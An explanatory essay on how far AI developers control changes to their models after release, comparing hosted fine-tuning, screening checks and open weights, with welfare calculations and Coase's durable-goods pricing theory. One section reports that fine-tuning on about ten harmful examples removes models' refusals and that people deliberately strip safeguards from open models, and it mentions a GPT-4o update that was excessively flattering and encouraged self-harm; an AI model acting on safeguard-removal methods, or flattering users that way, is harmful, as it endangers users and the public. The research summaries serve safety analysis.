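# Developer control over the modification of AI models after release: effects on competition, welfare and safety

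## Ways of supplying an AI model, and what the developer still controls afterwards

Firms that train general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, supply them in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers, or a cloud firm's, and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the model so that anyone can download it. A developer that hosts its model can decide who may adapt it, with what data and for how long, while one that publishes its model gives up most of that control and cannot regain it. The choice affects what users pay, which firms can enter the market, how much they invest in building on the model, and who bears the losses when a modified model does harm.

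A developer that publishes a model hands over its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. People usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data.

### The same change by two routes

Suppose two software firms, Alder and Birch, sell note-taking tools to doctors. Each wants to use a general-purpose model to turn dictation into notes in a fixed format.

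Alder uses OpenAI's hosted models. It sends requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and never receives the weights. To get the change it wants, Alder follows the steps in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. It uploads a file of example prompts with the answers it wants, at least 10 of them and preferably 50 to start. It then picks one of three base models, all from the GPT-4.1 family, and orders a training job, which OpenAI runs. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories, including self-harm, violence and sensitive data, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Doctors' notes routinely mention all three, so a legitimate customer could conceivably have its model blocked. If the model passes, Alder can call it by name through the API but doesn't receive its weights.

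Alder also had to start early, because OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting them from everyone else on 6 January 2027. Models already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, normally with at least six months' notice. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three, the retirement date was 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement, but it is not on the list of models that customers can tune this way.

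Birch downloads Muse Spark Open, the model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion weights, usually called parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free tools for training on examples and for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. Birch chooses the data, the method and the length of training. Nobody screens its training file or tests the resulting model, and the patients' dictation never leaves its machines.

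This arrangement also has disadvantages for Birch. Meta ran the model on two high-end Apple desktops with a combined terabyte of memory, but fine-tuning takes more resources than running, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* warns that operating such models at scale can demand a lot of computing and expertise. Birch's model has no retirement date, but it also gets no repairs unless Birch installs them.

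Birch also comes with some terms. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers the model, or outputs derived from it, as an API service. Meta can sue a firm that ignores this, but it cannot switch off the firm's copy of the model.

### The range of arrangements

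Alder's and Birch's positions are two points on a longer scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all to releases of weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. Four arrangements matter most for modification:

- **Hosted access:** customers use the model on its developer's or a cloud firm's servers, without a copy of the weights.
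- **Gated fine-tuning:** customers order fine-tuning through hosted access, on terms the provider sets and can withdraw. This is what Alder has.
- **Weights on signed terms:** the developer hands over the weights only to people who first accept an agreement, which may limit use, modification and passing the model on.
- **Open weights:** anyone may download the weights, often under a licence with some conditions.

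An open-weight model need not be open in other respects. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) draws the line between open and closed at the weights alone, because releasing them ends the developer's exclusive control over what others do with the model. *Untangling AI Openness*, by the legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, objects to any single line and splits an AI system into eight components, including data, code, weights and operating records, each of which can be more or less open. As they point out, policy debates often overlook these differences. For the narrower question of who can modify a model, though, access to the weights matters most.

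*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the powers a host keeps after release, such as monitoring, limiting the rate of use, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The host loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The table applies a similar list to the four arrangements.

| Control | Hosted access | Gated fine-tuning | Weights on signed terms | Open weights |
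|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, including the training data | No | No |
| Refusing a customer | At any time | At any time | Once, before the download | No |
| Limiting data or methods | Customers cannot train at all | Yes, and can test the result | On paper only | On paper, if the licence has such terms |
| Updating | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though customers must tune again on a new base model | Only if the holder installs it | Only if the holder installs it |
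| Withdrawing access | Yes | Yes | Can end permission, cannot remove the copy | Cannot remove the copy |
| Retiring the model | Yes | Yes, and tuned versions end with it | Can stop supplying it; copies still run | Can stop supplying it; copies still run |

A "yes" here means only that the developer has a means of control, which customers sometimes get round. Signed terms let a developer vet each user only once, but according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), they are often limited in practice at preventing unauthorised use or distribution.

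The controls in the two hosted columns belong to whoever runs the servers, who may not be the developer. Baseten, Together AI and several other firms rent out access to Muse Spark Open. These firms can monitor their customers and cut them off, but Meta can do so only through its licence with the host. That is probably why the $20 million condition applies to firms that resell access and not to someone like Birch.

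Publishing a model's weights also means that safety work has to happen before release. A host can monitor how people use a released model and tighten its filters, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that neither is possible after an open release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain its open-weight models for harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. To test this risk before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and concluded that even then the model fell short of the level the company classes as "High" capability. Meta likewise gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public.

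### Why "sale" is a loose word

People talk about firms selling AI models, but neither route looks much like the sale of a car.

Hosted access is similar to renting. Alder pays for use, keeps nothing when it stops paying, and can lose the product if the owner replaces it. This matters for pricing because economists have found that a maker who rents out a long-lasting product faces different incentives from one who sells it.

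Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can keep them for good and copy them at almost no cost. After Meta published Muse Spark Open, for example, Unsloth republished a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which anyone can download without going to Meta. Hosting sites can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues point out is a real obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already stored elsewhere.

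Developers often give away a model's weights and may earn money from a related product or service. For example, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. "Supply" is therefore a safer general term than "sale". Post-sale modification means any change that someone else makes to a model after the developer has supplied it, whether by sale, rental or gift.

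### Counting gains and harms

Whether control is good for society depends on how it affects buyers, the developer and everyone else. A hypothetical example helps to separate these effects.

A developer has built a model that three buyers each want to adapt. A hospital supplier would gain $100 from its version, a marketing firm $60, and a charity that works in a minority language $40. Running the model costs $10 per buyer. The marketing firm would use its version to write fake product reviews, which would cost shoppers and honest sellers $120.

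The developer's **profit** is its income minus its costs. **Consumer surplus** is what buyers gain minus what they pay. The $120 is an **externality**, a cost to people outside the transaction. Welfare is profit plus consumer surplus, minus the externality.

If the developer publishes the weights, all three buyers adapt the model and pay only the running cost. If it hosts the model and charges everyone the same price, its most profitable price is $60. At that price two buyers pay and the charity does not buy, so the developer earns $100 after running costs. It would earn only $90 by charging either $100 or $40.

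Suppose the law makes the developer pay for the harm from the fake reviews. Economists call this **internalisation**, because the party that causes a cost has to bear it and so takes it into account. The developer now refuses to supply the marketing firm. With the hospital supplier and the charity left, it makes the most profit by charging $100 and serving only the hospital supplier.

| Arrangement | Buyers served | Profit | Consumer surplus | Outside harm | Welfare |
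|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | All three | $0 | $170 | $120 | $50 |
| Hosted, developer does not pay for harm | Hospital supplier, marketing firm | $100 | $40 | $120 | $20 |
| Hosted, developer pays for harm | Hospital supplier | $90 | $0 | $0 | $90 |

The worst outcome occurs when the developer controls the model but isn't responsible for the harm it causes. The developer could have refused the marketing firm but had no reason to, so society got both the high price and the harm. Even the best row falls short of the $120 available if the hospital supplier and the charity both got the model at cost. If the harm were below $80, open weights would beat both kinds of hosting, and with no harm they would yield $170, compared with $140 for hosting.

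The calculation assumes the model has already been built. It leaves out a major consideration, which is that a developer that expected to earn nothing from the model might never have trained it.

So control can raise prices and block useful changes like the charity's, but it can also stop harmful ones like the marketing firm's. Advocates tend to stress either the harms of control or its benefits. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued, in a letter that Xu and colleagues cite, that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Toh and Jain accept most of those benefits for weaker models but would still keep the most capable ones off download sites.

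The marketing firm may not need this developer. If one rival publishes an equally capable model, the developer's refusal hardly affects the firm and protects nobody. Economists would call the rival's model a substitute. Here, substitute access means any other route to a comparable capability, including stealing a model or copying one through its outputs.

### Meta and OpenAI change course

Firms have not settled on one way of supplying models, and the same firm may supply different models in different ways. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from February 2023 through 2025, though with licence conditions. On 8 April 2026, it introduced Muse Spark through its own website and app, with a private API preview for selected users (Meta, 2026). Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which is fair, since an ordinary firm could buy access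 to those.

Meta did not keep its models closed for long. On 10 August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) contrasted the release with the US market, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep tight control of the weights of their most advanced models. Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, six months after the hosted original.

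In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use. It kept its flagship models hosted, and nine months later it began to close self-serve fine-tuning on them, without giving a reason in its notice to customers. From 6 January 2027 a firm in Alder's position will be able to retrain gpt-oss however it likes, but will have no self-serve way to train a new version of any model OpenAI hosts.

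## How well control over modification holds in practice

Alder can still order a tuned model from OpenAI until 6 January. Following one order from start to finish shows how many chances a provider has to stop a change it doesn't want. Microsoft sells many of the same models through its own cloud and explains some of the steps more fully than OpenAI.

### One order, from upload to retirement

The provider screens Alder's uploaded examples before training starts. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds anything above a set severity. Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure and doesn't charge for the attempt. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own filters for their live models. Microsoft wrote this when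 GPT-4o and GPT-4 were its best tunable models, so some details may have changed.

If the file passes, Alder may adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, before starting the job. Training takes minutes or hours, and OpenAI saves a version of the model after each pass. Alder can use any of the last three, which helps if the final one has memorised the examples instead of learning the pattern.

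Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that the company uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can represent the change as the product of two grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. This makes tuning cheap, and it can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

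The finished model then has to pass a test. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and measures how often it gives harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't use the model and doesn't pay for the training. OpenAI reports which of its 13 categories the model failed, so a customer can add better examples and try again. Microsoft also runs its safety evaluations when a customer pauses a job and wants to use the partly trained model.

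Microsoft also charges an hourly fee to host a tuned model, whether or not anyone uses it. It takes down any tuned model that has been idle for more than 15 days, though the customer can deploy it again.

A provider that hosts its model can monitor its use, because every request passes through the provider's servers. In November 2026 Google let firms that resell access to its Gemini models attach an anonymous label to each of their users. With these labels, Google can trace a violation to one user and need not act against the reseller's whole project, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A host can also undo its own mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to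 encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

The last step is retirement, which Microsoft schedules for 18 months after a model's general release. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months, and reserves the right to act sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

### What customers can tune in late 2026

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compiled a table of the modifications eight developers allowed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers tune closed models, though Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. The lists for OpenAI and Google are now out of date, and the table didn't cover Microsoft.

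| Provider | Tunable closed models, November 2025 | Latest position | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Training only in Google's US and EU regions |
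| Microsoft | Not covered | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini (May 2026) | Files under 512 MB; GPT-5 for selected customers only |

OpenAI's list is shorter because OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for removal on the same day as GPT-4.1 nano. Microsoft's list has probably shrunk too, since in June the company scheduled the GPT-4.1 models for retirement on 14 October. Microsoft (2026) had still been expanding its tuning service in April 2026, when it extended o4-mini training to more than 13 regions three weeks before OpenAI announced that it was closing its own service. Microsoft also promoted itself as the only remaining place to tune GPT-4o, and planned to keep tuned versions running until 31 March 2027.

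Besides the supervised fine-tuning that Alder uses, the main methods are preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning. In preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which Microsoft offers for o4-mini, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. Whatever the method, customers face limits on training time and data. For example, Google capped the training set for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 10 million text examples. Google Cloud also excluded tuning from its service guarantees.

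None of the three providers offers open access to tuning on its best models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and its release notes don't mention tuning for any of them. The only models it lets customers tune belong to its faster, cheaper Flash line. These limits stop all tuning of the most capable closed models, useful as well as harmful.

Microsoft also offers supervised fine-tuning of four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b. Any checks it makes on this service matter much less, because a customer it turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

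### What further training does to safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo much of that training. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's tuning service, and Llama-2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this cost less than $0.20.

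The tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that did not appear in the ten examples. The researchers concluded that the models already had the abilities needed and that tuning had only removed their tendency to refuse.

They then tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets of the kind researchers use to improve general ability. Refusals weakened again, though by less, so a customer can weaken a model's protections by accident. The brief gives the example of a firm that customises a model for a school app without realising that doing so has removed the protections.

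The models behind these results have since been replaced several times, but later work is consistent with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard evaluations often failed to detect it. This is worrying for Alder, whose protection depends on the provider's standard evaluation. Microsoft (2026) warned that safety training can be more fragile than teams assume once someone adapts a model, and that small amounts of data can meaningfully shift the model's safety behaviour. The post adds that current safety training does reduce harmful outputs in many real deployments.

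People also remove safeguards deliberately. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically for this purpose, and they report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues judged that a closed model with a tuning service was about as exposed as an open one, and that no existing protection was foolproof. Determined customers can get past screening, and several of the later studies that Casper and colleagues cite also used tuning services. But I don't think the two arrangements are equally exposed today, because testing the finished model can catch damage that inspecting the training file would miss.

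The host can also close the account of a customer who gets past the checks, if it notices. It is hard to say how often the checks succeed, because OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation describes them but gives no detection rates.

### Legitimate jobs that fail the checks

Screening also blocks legitimate modifications. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation building a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. Microsoft's check rejected 70 items in the training data for violence, and the classifier would have been useless without them. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to adjust the filters on its live models, but that approval didn't apply to training.

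OpenAI's customers have had similar trouble. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a training file for all its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reran an old job with identical data and settings, and the new model failed the safety test that the original had passed. According to the reply on the forum, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

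These complaints come from support forums, so they show that wrongful rejections happen but not how common they are. Even a low rate would affect many people. OpenAI has reported that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after its service opened in August 2023. If 1% of 200,000 jobs were wrongly rejected, that would be 2,000 jobs.

Retiring models probably harms legitimate customers more than screening does. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer was using a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in its live product. The model was due to shut down on 17 June 2026, and Google did not yet offer tuning on any newer model. Google made Gemini 3 tuning generally available four months after that date, and only for Flash models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer on OpenAI's forum uses a tuned GPT-4.1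 to write fictional characters, and had found that careful prompts and reference documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent.

Providers could reduce wrongful rejections by checking the customer as well as the file. They already check customers for ordinary use in computer security, where the same skills can serve attackers and defenders. According to Google Cloud, organisations that pass Anthropic's verification can use several Claude models for defensive work without the usual restrictions. Ayala's organisation would have benefited from a similar check for tuning. However, vetting costs money, and a small charity would find it harder to pass than a large company would.

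### What a licence can enforce

Birch faces none of these checks and has only Meta's licence to obey. A licence works only if the developer can discover a breach and act on it, and Özcan and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. They conclude that policymakers should worry more about who can get the weights than about the legal terms attached to them.

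That seems right for a foreign army or an anonymous hobbyist, but less so for an established business. A cloud firm that resells Muse Spark Open has a public product, assets and a reputation, so Meta can see a breach and sue over it. Licences therefore protect the developer's revenue better than they protect the public. Some aren't designed to protect the public at all. Özcan and colleagues point out that standard software licences, like the one on gpt-oss, deal mainly with copyright and redistribution.

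Better detection might help a little. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods for reconstructing a family tree of models from their weights. They suggest that such tools could help enforce licences. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in a model. A lasting mark has to be in the weights, because a user can switch off a mark that depends on special software running when the model writes. Tracing by weights fails when a firm keeps its modified model on its own servers, because outsiders cannot examine the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face have access to far more models, but Casper and colleagues report that these sites struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules.

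### Weights that resist retraining

A developer can supply an open-weight model with filters that check its inputs and outputs. But these are separate programs that anyone running the model can leave out, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights.

Researchers have tried to build models that stay safe when someone retrains them. They measure success partly by how many training steps a defence withstands, where each step updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. Researchers who propose defences against retraining often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. The longest-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

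Part of that gap may come from the units, since a step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps is not much, and the best defences may last about as long as one routine tuning job. OpenAI's sample job makes 10 passes through its data, one example at a time, so with the 50 examples OpenAI recommends, it would take 500 steps.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, which leaves less for an attacker to uncover. Casper and colleagues think this is more promising. They cite 2025 work by O'Brien, a co-author of their review, in which a model trained on data filtered to remove material on biological threats resisted thousands of steps of retraining. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

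Filtering training data seems to work when a developer removes a whole area of science, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear how to apply it to skills like hacking, which defenders need as much as attackers do. A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies the relevant text. OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

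Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it isn't clear that any current defence seriously hinders an attacker. They argue that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this a nuisance. Few developers have tried to do even that. In the Future of Life Institute's table, seven of the eight developers had published weights for at least one model, and none of those releases had tamper-resistant safeguards.

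Developers might keep more control through arrangements that fall between hosting a model and fully releasing it. A developer could give users part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or release it in encrypted form. All of these are at an early stage. Encrypted systems, for example, are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Muse Spark Open.

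### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that can't prevent retraining can still find out beforehand what it would produce. To do this, OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for misuse. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that it came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about hands-on biology and troubleshooting. The best models on this test, both open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers accepted that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

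One argument for the release was that other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well, so it would give attackers little they couldn't already get. This is reasonable for a single decision. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release, so freely available capability can rise step by step without any single release looking risky.

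The test also measured only what OpenAI could do with the model in the summer of 2025, and someone with better methods might later get more out of the same weights. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, so OpenAI could not have acted on a worse result found after release.

### Harm prevented and useful changes lost

To compare these arrangements, an economist needs to know what share of harmful changes each one stops and what share of legitimate changes it stops by mistake. The three buyers from the earlier example show how these two shares interact. Suppose the provider charges only the running cost of the model, so that pricing does not affect the comparison, and that a buyer it turns away has no other provider. Serving the hospital supplier and the charity then adds $120 to welfare. Serving the marketing firm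 adds the firm's $50 gain minus the harm its fake reviews do to everyone else.

If control stops a share *p* of harmful changes and a share *q* of legitimate changes, and the harm is *H*, expected welfare is 120(1 − *q*) + (50 − *H*)(1 − *p*). The shares in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Harmful changes stopped | Legitimate changes stopped | Welfare if harm is $120 | Welfare if harm is $500 |
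|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0% | 0% | $50 | −$330 |
| Poor screening | 50% | 20% | $61 | −$129 |
| Accurate screening | 90% | 5% | $107 | $69 |
| Very strict screening | 99% | 45% | $65 | $62 |
| No tuning allowed | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Screening is better than open weights when *p*(*H* − 50) is greater than 120*q*. If harm is $120, a check that stops 90% of harmful changes is worthwhile as long as it wrongly stops fewer than about 52% of legitimate ones. If harm is $500, the same check is worthwhile however many legitimate changes it stops. Banning tuning altogether is the worst option when harm is $120, but at $500 it is better than open weights or poor screening. The right amount of control therefore depends heavily on how harmful the worst uses are, and a provider could sensibly be strict with one model and relaxed with another.

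The evidence suggests that *p* is close to zero for open weights once somebody sets out to remove the safeguards, and that both shares are 100% for closed models that nobody outside can tune. Neither share is public for gated fine-tuning, the most interesting case. *p* also varies with the type of harm. The marketing firm would probably pass every check that OpenAI and Microsoft describe, because a file of cheerful product reviews contains no violence, hate or self-harm. OpenAI would have to catch the firm later, from how it used the model. Providers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many tuning jobs they reject and how many of those rejections turn out to be mistakes.

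## Renting versus selling a durable good

A developer that controls who can use and modify its model also controls the price. How much it can charge depends partly on whether customers rent the model or hold a copy. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between renting and selling durable goods, which are products such as land, cars and machines that remain useful for years.

### Coase's argument

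In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Ronald Coase asked what a supplier would charge if it owned the whole stock of a good that never wears out. According to VoxEU, his example was a single owner of all the land in the United States.

An ordinary monopolist would hold some land back to keep the price high. But after selling that limited amount, the owner can make more money by selling some of the rest for less. The lower price costs it nothing on the plots it has already sold, because other people own those now. Buyers expect the price to fall, so they wait. Coase concluded that an owner able to change its price quickly would have to start at the competitive price, the one that would result from many rival sellers. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) describes the monopolist as competing with its own future selves.

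The argument doesn't apply to consumables such as bread. *The Durapolist Puzzle* (Orbach) explains that people who use up a product come back for more, so demand stays fairly steady. Someone who buys a durable good has little reason to come back, so the seller is left with the customers who refused its first price.

Coase also saw a way out, which was to rent the good instead of selling it.

### Two periods, rented and sold

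Suppose that demand for one period's use of a product is *p* = 100 − *q*. Of 100 customers, the one who values the product most would pay almost 100 to use it for one period, the next would pay 1 less, and so on down to almost nothing. The product lasts two periods and costs nothing to make, and money next period is worth as much as money now.

A firm that rents out the product earns *q*(100 − *q*) each period. It earns the most, 2,500, by charging 50 and serving 50 customers. In the second period it faces the same 100 customers, so the same price is still best, and it earns 5,000 in total.

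A customer who buys the product can use it in both periods. If the seller could promise never to cut its price, it would sell 50 units at 100 and also earn 5,000. But customers have no reason to believe that promise, because after the first period 50 customers remain, none willing to pay more than 50, and the seller could earn another 625 by selling to 25 of them at 25. A customer who values each period's use at 50 can therefore wait and buy the product for 25 in the second period. That customer will pay at most 75 in the first period instead of 100, so the seller earns 3,750 in the first period and 625 in the second, a total of 4,375.

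The seller can do slightly better by working backwards from the second period:

1. If it sells *q*₁ units in the first period, the keenest remaining customer values a period's use at 100 − *q*₁. The best second-period price is half of that, and it sells (100 − *q*₁)/2 units.
2. The last customer to buy in the first period must gain as much from buying as from waiting. The first price is therefore that customer's value for one period plus the price expected in the next, which comes to 1.5(100 − *q*₁).
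3. Total revenue is 1.5*q*₁(100 − *q*₁) + (100 − *q*₁)²/4, which is highest when *q*₁ is 40.

So the firm sells 40 units at 90 and then 30 at 30, earning 3,600 + 900 = 4,500. The table compares the two arrangements with giving the product away, but excludes harm to third parties.

| Arrangement | Price | Users in each period | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 50, then 50 | 50, then 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
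| Selling | 90, then 30 | 40, then 70 | 4,500 | 3,250 | 7,750 |
| Free from the start | 0 | 100, then 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The firm earns 500 less by selling than by renting, and customers gain 750. No customer is worse off, although ten who would have rented in both periods now wait until the second to buy.

*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow 1982) makes Coase's informal argument precise with a two-period model. *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (Waldman 2004) explains why renting removes the firm's incentive to cut its price later. A seller that puts more units on the market lowers the value of the ones it sold earlier, but their owners bear that loss. A firm that rents out its products still owns them, so it bears the loss itself.

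Coase's stronger claim was about sellers that can change their price at any moment. If the seller in the example sets four prices over the same two periods, it earns about 3,880. With 12 prices it earns about 2,830, and with 24 about 2,210. A firm that rents earns 5,000 in every case.

### When a seller can keep its price up

Later economists found that the conjecture depends on several conditions, including that customers look only at current and expected prices, not at the seller's record. If customers do consider its record, a seller can build a reputation for never discounting. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that it may then recover some or all of its market power.

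If even the least interested customer would pay more than the product costs to make, the seller has no reason to charge less than that customer would pay. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) notes that in this case, when the seller can revise its offer very often, its profit falls to that customer's valuation.

Wear also helps the seller, because customers come back to replace worn-out products. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, found that when a good depreciates, the competitive outcome is only one of the possible outcomes. Production costs that rise with the speed of production have a similar effect, because customers expect the price to fall slowly and have less reason to wait.

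A seller can also bind itself by contract. In the example, it could sell 50 units at 100 and promise to refund buyers the difference if it later charged less. The remaining customers would pay no more than 50 for one period's use, so a price cut would cost at least 2,500 in refunds and bring in at most 625.

Because such contracts are often practical, Waldman thinks sellers rarely face the exact pricing problem Coase described. He expects the same kind of problem to arise more often in decisions that are hard to write into a contract, such as how much to spend on research and when to launch a new product.

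Renting also has drawbacks. A customer who accepts a high rent reveals that it might pay even more, so customers may hold back to avoid an increase, which economists call the ratchet effect. This could matter for hosted AI because the provider can see how much each customer uses the model, although public price lists limit the effect. According to *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist*, a maker that has to reach its customers through intermediaries does better with ones that sell its product than with ones that rent it out.

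### New versions and planned obsolescence

Orbach imagines a monopolist that can make light bulbs lasting either one year or ten, at the same cost. It could make only the ten-year bulb and charge more for it, but customers who expect the price to fall won't pay the full value of ten years of light. A one-year bulb leaves the seller less time to cut its price before customers need another, so it can be more profitable than the ten-year bulb even though it wastes resources.

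A firm can also shorten a product's useful life by launching a better one. Suppose 50 customers each value a program at 50 a year for two years. The firm sells it to them for 100 each and earns 5,000. A year later it could spend 800 on a new version worth 60 a year, whose files the old version can't open. The old version would then be worth only 30, so each customer would pay 30 to upgrade. The upgrade would bring in 1,500, for a profit of 700.

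But the new version adds only 10 of value for each of 50 customers, or 500 in total, and it cost 800 to develop. Customers who foresee the upgrade will pay only 80 for the original, so the firm earns 4,000 + 1,500 − 800, or 4,700. It would have been better off if it could have promised not to launch the upgrade.

If the firm had rented the program out instead, the new version would have raised the second year's rent by 10, for a gain of 500, so the firm would not have spent 800 on it. Waldman reports that renting can typically remove the incentive for wasteful new versions, just as it removes the incentive to cut prices.

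### From machines to model weights

Coase and Bulow wrote decades before anyone sold access to large AI models, so applying their results to model weights is an inference. Recent papers make parts of the comparison. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe firms that use models through an API as renting intelligence on demand. *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025) observes that when a platform fine-tunes a model and keeps the weights hidden, the customer must keep paying per token (a small unit of text). *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Coase's problem to AI chips, but not to the models that run on them.

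Hosted access corresponds to the renting row of the table. Publishing the weights corresponds to the bottom row, selling a product whose price falls to zero on the first day.

Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of open models changed a model's price in 5.5% of weeks, compared with 1.8% for closed models. Most closed models' prices never changed after launch, and new versions often cost about the same as the ones they replaced. This roughly matches the theory's prediction for a firm that rents, though a firm that simply wanted a reputation for steady prices might behave the same way.

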